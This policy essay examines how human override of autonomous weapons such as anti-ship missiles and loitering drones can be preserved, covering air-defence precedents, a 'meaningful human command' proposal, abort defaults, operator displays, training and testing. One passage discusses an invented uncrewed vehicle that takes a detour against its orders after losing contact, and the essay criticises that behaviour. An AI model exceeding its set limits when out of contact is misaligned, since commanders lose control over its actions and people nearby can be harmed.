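### Has air defence already lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that armies have been redefining acceptable control for decades without saying so. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems and examined five cases in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that as software took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it, a role both minimal and "impossibly complex". Even where a rule requires human approval, that approval can become a brief chance to veto once the system is working at machine speed.

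They conclude that practice has established an unspoken norm that a few seconds of supervision count as appropriate. Campaigners for a treaty have mostly not challenged this norm. The campaigners treat air defences as acceptable because these systems work within tight limits, shoot mainly at munitions and allow a human to override them.

The argument exposes a weakness in the launch account. Horowitz and Scharre say that a workable definition must not exclude weapons that armies now use without controversy. If that is the test, each weapon that people get used to makes the next one easier to accept. Drones with last-mile guidance were rare in 2024 and common by 2026, so a definition written today could not exclude them.

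However, the five cases are all failures, so they can show how supervision breaks down but not how often. Bode and Watts trace the loss of control to supersonic aircraft and faster missiles, which left gunners too little time to respond, and better rules could not have removed that cause. A ship facing such a missile may have no defence except a quick automatic shot.

That excuse does not easily apply to the weapons compared here. The battery that attacks the frigate chooses when to fire, and can usually wait for better information without being hit. A missile defence system also looks for small, fast-approaching objects, which are seldom civilian, whereas an anti-ship missile looks for ships in waters that civilians use. Air defence is therefore a poor precedent for offensive weapons, even if its own standard of supervision is the best available.

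### Would "command" be a better aim than "control"?

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with *meaningful human command*. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders write advance directives on what a weapon may do in various situations, much as patients do for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues instead connect the term to *mission command*, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, then letting them decide how. Commanders would give machines orders in the same way.

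One objection to relying on human override is that control depends on a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person wastes the machine's speed. On this view, a commander who has stated a purpose and set limits needs neither the link nor the wait. This approach seems well suited to a drone that has lost its link, because its pilot could have specified beforehand when it should abort.

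Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented story about an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour later and approves, and Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success.

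An ambulance that loses contact should probably be allowed to depart from its orders to get a soldier to a surgeon, since it can turn around if the detour proves to be a bad idea. Now suppose a missile has orders to attack a frigate inside a certain area, but it loses contact and its software finds a likely match slightly outside. Attacking would also serve the commander's broader purpose, but if the ship is neutral, the commander's later approval or disapproval makes no difference to its crew. Allowing a weapon to exceed a limit when it is out of contact therefore largely defeats the purpose of the limit.

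Mission command also depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues concede machines cannot provide. A human subordinate who receives a vague order can recognise that it did not foresee the ferry, while software may follow the same order without detecting a problem. They argue that a commander can still have confidence in a machine tested and certified for the mission. That is reasonable if the tests resembled the mission, but an enemy will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover. They also want the robot to confirm that it has understood the commander's intent and to present its initial plans. This could expose a misunderstanding before contact is lost, but it cannot help if the situation changes afterwards.

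Hepworth and colleagues' criticism of meaningful human control applies only to the intervention account, because they define such control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. The launch and tracking accounts already allow people to finish their part before the attack. Hepworth and colleagues also say that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people decide to deploy every weapon. But that chain is not enough for meaningful control if only the programmer understands the seeker and only the commander accepts responsibility.

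"Command" still usefully describes what people can do when they expect to lose contact. A drone's pilot can order it to attack a specific truck only if the truck is on a specific road within the next 30 seconds, and otherwise to land in a field. These orders work only if the software follows them strictly, even when breaking one would seem to help the mission.

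## What can keep override possible for longer?

Militaries already use some measures that could help people stop a weapon later in its flight, but others are only proposals. An override requires a working link, information that shows the error, enough time, and a person with the authority and readiness to act. The table shows which of these four requirements each measure helps meet.

| Measure | What it helps | Evidence so far | Main cost |
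|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and type of target | Information, because there are fewer objects to confuse; the limits also hold without a link | Long in use, but without public figures on mistakes prevented | Missed targets |
| Confirmation before the weapon commits | Readiness, and information if the screen shows the seeker's choice | In use on some drones; small experiments | Needs a link and an attentive person |
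| Abort if no approval arrives | None of the four; it prevents an attack when one of them fails | Used in a nuclear torpedo | Wasted weapons |
| Spaced arrivals | Time | Only proposed | Weapons become easier to shoot down |
| More supervisors | Time and readiness | In use on drone crews and Aegis ships | Staff |
| Displays of evidence and alternatives | Information | Tested for retargeting; mostly proposed for seekers | Slower decisions, more data to send |
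| Training in disagreement | Readiness | Only proposed | Simulator time, needless aborts |
| Advance control directives | Authority | Only proposed, though existing orders do part of the job | Planning time |

### Smaller search areas

According to Work, the US military restricted its earlier autonomous weapons to certain classes of target and to a set search area and duration. The weapons would not attack an object that did not match their library of approved targets. Even with such limits, the LOCAAS loitering weapon could search 62 square miles, and officials thought it too risky to field. Boulanin and colleagues propose controls on both the weapon and the place where armies use it.

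A list of permitted targets does little to protect a tanker that the seeker has mistaken for a warship, because the list relies on the same recognition. A limit on area does not depend on recognition. In the shipping lane, the frigate could be anywhere in about 170 square kilometres after twelve minutes. If the patrol aircraft reports the frigate's position two minutes before the seeker starts searching, that area shrinks to about five square kilometres. With one merchant ship for every 20 square kilometres, the larger area would contain eight or nine merchant ships, and the smaller area would contain one in about a quarter of launches.

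This requires a link to the missile and an aircraft close enough to see the frigate. If the update never arrives, a missile allowed to search only five square kilometres will probably miss a frigate that has turned.

### Asking before the weapon commits

Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the link to their operators. But operators still largely piloted them and gave up control only at the final dive, according to Just Security. A missile could similarly require a person's confirmation before its seeker takes over.

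If that confirmation comes before the missile's seeker has found a ship, the operator can only repeat the decision made at launch. To catch a wrong choice, the operator needs to see the ship the seeker has picked while there is still time to refuse.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, favour approval control ("management by consent") over veto control ("management by exception"), except when almost no time is left. They argue that having to approve each step keeps operators engaged and so reduces automation bias. Both work for a contractor, and their article for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany reports no original experiment. Ruff's experiments with up to four drones also favoured approval control, though a heavier workload could reverse that result.

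Designers could also slow the weapon down. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that armies may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. The subsonic missile in the earlier worked example left 40 seconds for human judgement. If it flew one 60-second circle after finding a ship, the operator would have 100 seconds. The circle would use about 14 kilometres of range and give the frigate's defences another minute to shoot the missile down.

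If no approval arrives, the missile could come down in the sea by default. A jammed link or an overloaded operator would then not lead to an attack on the ferry, although nobody would have more time or information. The nuclear-armed Mark 45 torpedo worked in much the same way.

Besides wasting missiles, this default may encourage operators to approve too much. An operator who knows that a missile will be wasted if they don't respond may press "yes" at a busy moment without looking. A navy could test for this by planting mistakes in its exercises. If a crew approves every planted mistake, its approval is not a safeguard.

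### Spending missiles or staff to gain time

Spacing missiles 15 seconds apart would let one supervisor check four of them, but it would also give the target ship more time to shoot them down. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frigate can shoot at two missiles at once and stops three-quarters of those it shoots at. If four arrive together, an average of 2.5 get through. If they arrive far enough apart for the frigate to shoot at each one, the average falls to one, and the attacker would need ten missiles to bring it back to 2.5. No public trial appears to have tested spacing as an aid to supervision.

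With four supervisors, the missiles could still arrive together, and each person would have the full 40 seconds for one missile. Reaper and Aegis crews already divide their work among several people. The supervisors would also need authority to abort. If all four had to ask the same commander, the last request would wait while the commander handled the others.

A navy could need fewer staff if it alerted a person only when something changed. Devitt gives the example of the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean by itself and switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, such as to avoid a collision. This could work well for a long, quiet flight. It would not help if the seeker were following the wrong ship with high confidence, because nothing would trigger an alert.

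### Showing the operator why

In the UNIDIR report *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) accepts that interfaces let people monitor a remote system and retake control. How well this works depends on where people use the system, the design of the controls, the operators' training, and the particular difficulties of software that learns.

The Department of Defense directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, for instance because they show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The interfaces must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

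The first requirement would rule out a screen like the one in Trabucco's scenario, which displayed what looked like a request for approval although the drone would fire without it. But a missile could meet the second by reporting only that its seeker was working, and not which ship the seeker had picked. The third can hardly require an abort command for every weapon in flight, because the same directive permits fire-and-forget missiles.

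The 2023 edition also calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit. In comments published by CNAS (2023), Scharre notes that deep neural networks often have problems with transparency and explainability. These personnel might be engineers rather than the weapon's operator, who could still see only a label and a score.

Devitt imagines a sensor that classifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. The operator might spot the trick if shown the image, but might miss it if shown only a list of other possible classifications, because the list would include "decoy" only if developers had trained the model on decoys.

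Cowen and Williams want displays to show the steps behind a machine's decision, and to warn people when software is compensating for a fault. Their example is an uncrewed boat that increases engine power to hold its speed, perhaps because seaweed has fouled the propeller. An operator who sees only a steady speed may not learn of the problem until the boat fails. Similarly, a missile could report each time its seeker lost the frigate it was tracking and locked on again, since it might have locked on to a different ship.

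The evidence for such displays is limited. The decision matrix for Tomahawks helped people choose which missile to redirect, but judging what a seeker has found is a different task. More information can also slow people down. Devitt cites research by Rydmark and colleagues showing that uncertainty in a description of risk may delay decisions, although training people beforehand to handle uncertain information can make them faster. For a drone with an eight-second window, showing the operator many alternatives could do more harm than good.

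### Practising disagreement

The Department of Defense directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities and in exercising judgement, but it does not specifically require them to practise rejecting the machine's answer. Cowen and Williams recommend that operators rehearse critical events in simulations, criticise the machine's proposals and work through what might happen if they chose differently.

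Training operators with realistic software errors is a reasonable idea, but there is little evidence for it. Given Parasuraman and Manzey's findings on training, telling operators to be sceptical is unlikely to be enough. Practice might work better because operators otherwise see so few errors. If the software is wrong once in 500 cases and an operator checks 20 a week, the operator will see a mistake about once every 25 weeks. If instructors put an error in one of every 20 exercise cases, an operator who did 20 exercise cases a week would see one error a week.

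Operators might then expect too many errors and abort attacks that should continue, so instructors should count needless aborts as well as errors that operators miss. Devitt warns that people who cannot keep up with a machine may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, because they fear blame. If a commander punishes someone for wasting a missile over an honest doubt, the rest of the crew will probably be slower to abort next time.

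### Orders written before launch

Devitt proposes that a commander approve an *advance control directive* before sending out a weapon that may lose contact. This document would describe the weapon, the conditions it can cope with and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and what data the weapon must keep for a later review.

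The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulations, they would slow down events that last seconds and speed up patrols that last weeks, so that people could follow what the machine did and decide what it should do next time. One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a set of rules for a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship.

For the missile in the shipping lane, the directive might permit an attack only within two kilometres of the frigate's last reported position, and only if no other vessel was within one kilometre. Otherwise the missile would come down in a chosen area of sea. The directive could also let the battery's operator abort on a report from the aircraft's crew, without asking the commander. That permission would do the most to keep override possible, because nobody would have to decide who had the authority to abort during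 the last forty seconds.

Medical experience is a reason for caution about advance directives for weapons. Devitt reports much evidence that patients' advance directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and real decisions seldom match the ones people planned for. War is at least as hard to foresee. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions and that a machine, unlike a patient, has no wishes that might change. That makes the weapon more predictable, but it does not help if the weapon encounters something the directive's writers did not plan for, such as a ferry.

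A directive also depends on what the commander knows. Devitt argues that commanders cannot take moral responsibility for a decision if they received only part of the relevant information. A commander who signs the rules for the missile should therefore know how often its seeker confuses tankers with frigates.

### Testing the abort function

A useful test of an abort button has to show whether a crew will notice a mistake and press the button in time, as well as whether the command reaches the weapon. Pressing it with plenty of time left tests only the second. For the subsonic missile with its ten-second delay, testers could vary when the crew first sees that the missile is following a tanker, using 45, 30, 20 and 12 seconds before impact. At 12 seconds the crew would have only two seconds to decide, so nearly all the aborts should fail. The trials with earlier warnings would show how much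 time crews need.

Some alarms should be ambiguous, with a blurred image of a ship that might be the frigate or a tanker. The ship should sometimes be the frigate, so that testers can count needless aborts. In other trials, two missiles should go wrong at once, or one should go wrong while a superior is asking the operator about something else.

Testers would need about 300 abort attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that an abort fails less than once in 100 attempts. Crews could make that many attempts in a simulator, but no navy is likely to fire 300 missiles to test aborts. A few live firings could check the link and the missile's response, and testers could then use the results in the simulator.

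Crews should repeat the tests when developers change the recognition software, even if the abort function stays the same. Suppose the old model first flags a tanker as uncertain at 12 kilometres, but a retrained model does so only at 5 kilometres. The abort command still works, but the crew has 11 seconds to intervene instead of 40.

The Department of Defense directive requires testing after such changes to ensure that "critical safety features" have not degraded. It does not define these features, so a service could check the abort command without checking whether crews still had time to use it. The directive also does not specify tests with late, ambiguous or simultaneous alarms. It encourages automated testing, which is good at finding software faults but cannot show how a tired operator will react.

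The 2012 edition required tests of every new operating state, meaning any new condition or mode the system can run in. The 2023 edition leaves more of this testing to the direction of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. It also requires developers to be able to reprogram AI systems quickly with new data. This helps them correct a dangerous fault, but frequent changes mean more retesting.

Monitoring after deployment may be patchy too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, but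 the division that helps staff follow the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### Would the more careful side lose?

A navy that spaces out its missiles, waits for approval and aborts when the link fails may lose to one that does none of these things. Its enemy can exploit the restrictions by jamming the link or keeping a frigate beside a ferry. Losing the battle could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than a few mistaken attacks would.

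Military leaders are also under pressure to move faster. On September 30, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A commander who accepts that view may see every extra check as a delay, though Hegseth was not speaking about override in particular.

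The reply is that unintended attacks also weaken the side that makes them. A missile that hits a tanker instead of the frigate it was meant for leaves the frigate afloat. Patriot batteries lost the authority to fire on their own after they shot down two allied aircraft. Work writes that misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and are a leading cause of friendly fire. But people made most of those mistakes in Afghanistan, so Work's figures support better recognition software at least as much as human override.

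This reply is convincing for measures that have little downside in battle, such as clearer displays, realistic practice and permission to abort without asking. A navy has reason to adopt them whatever its enemy does, because they also help its missiles hit the right ship. The reply is less convincing for spacing and automatic aborts, which could let an enemy ship survive and fire back. A navy might use those two measures only in crowded waters, but an enemy could then keep its frigates among merchant ships. The navy would need another way to attack the frigates, such as a weapon whose operator can see the target until impact.
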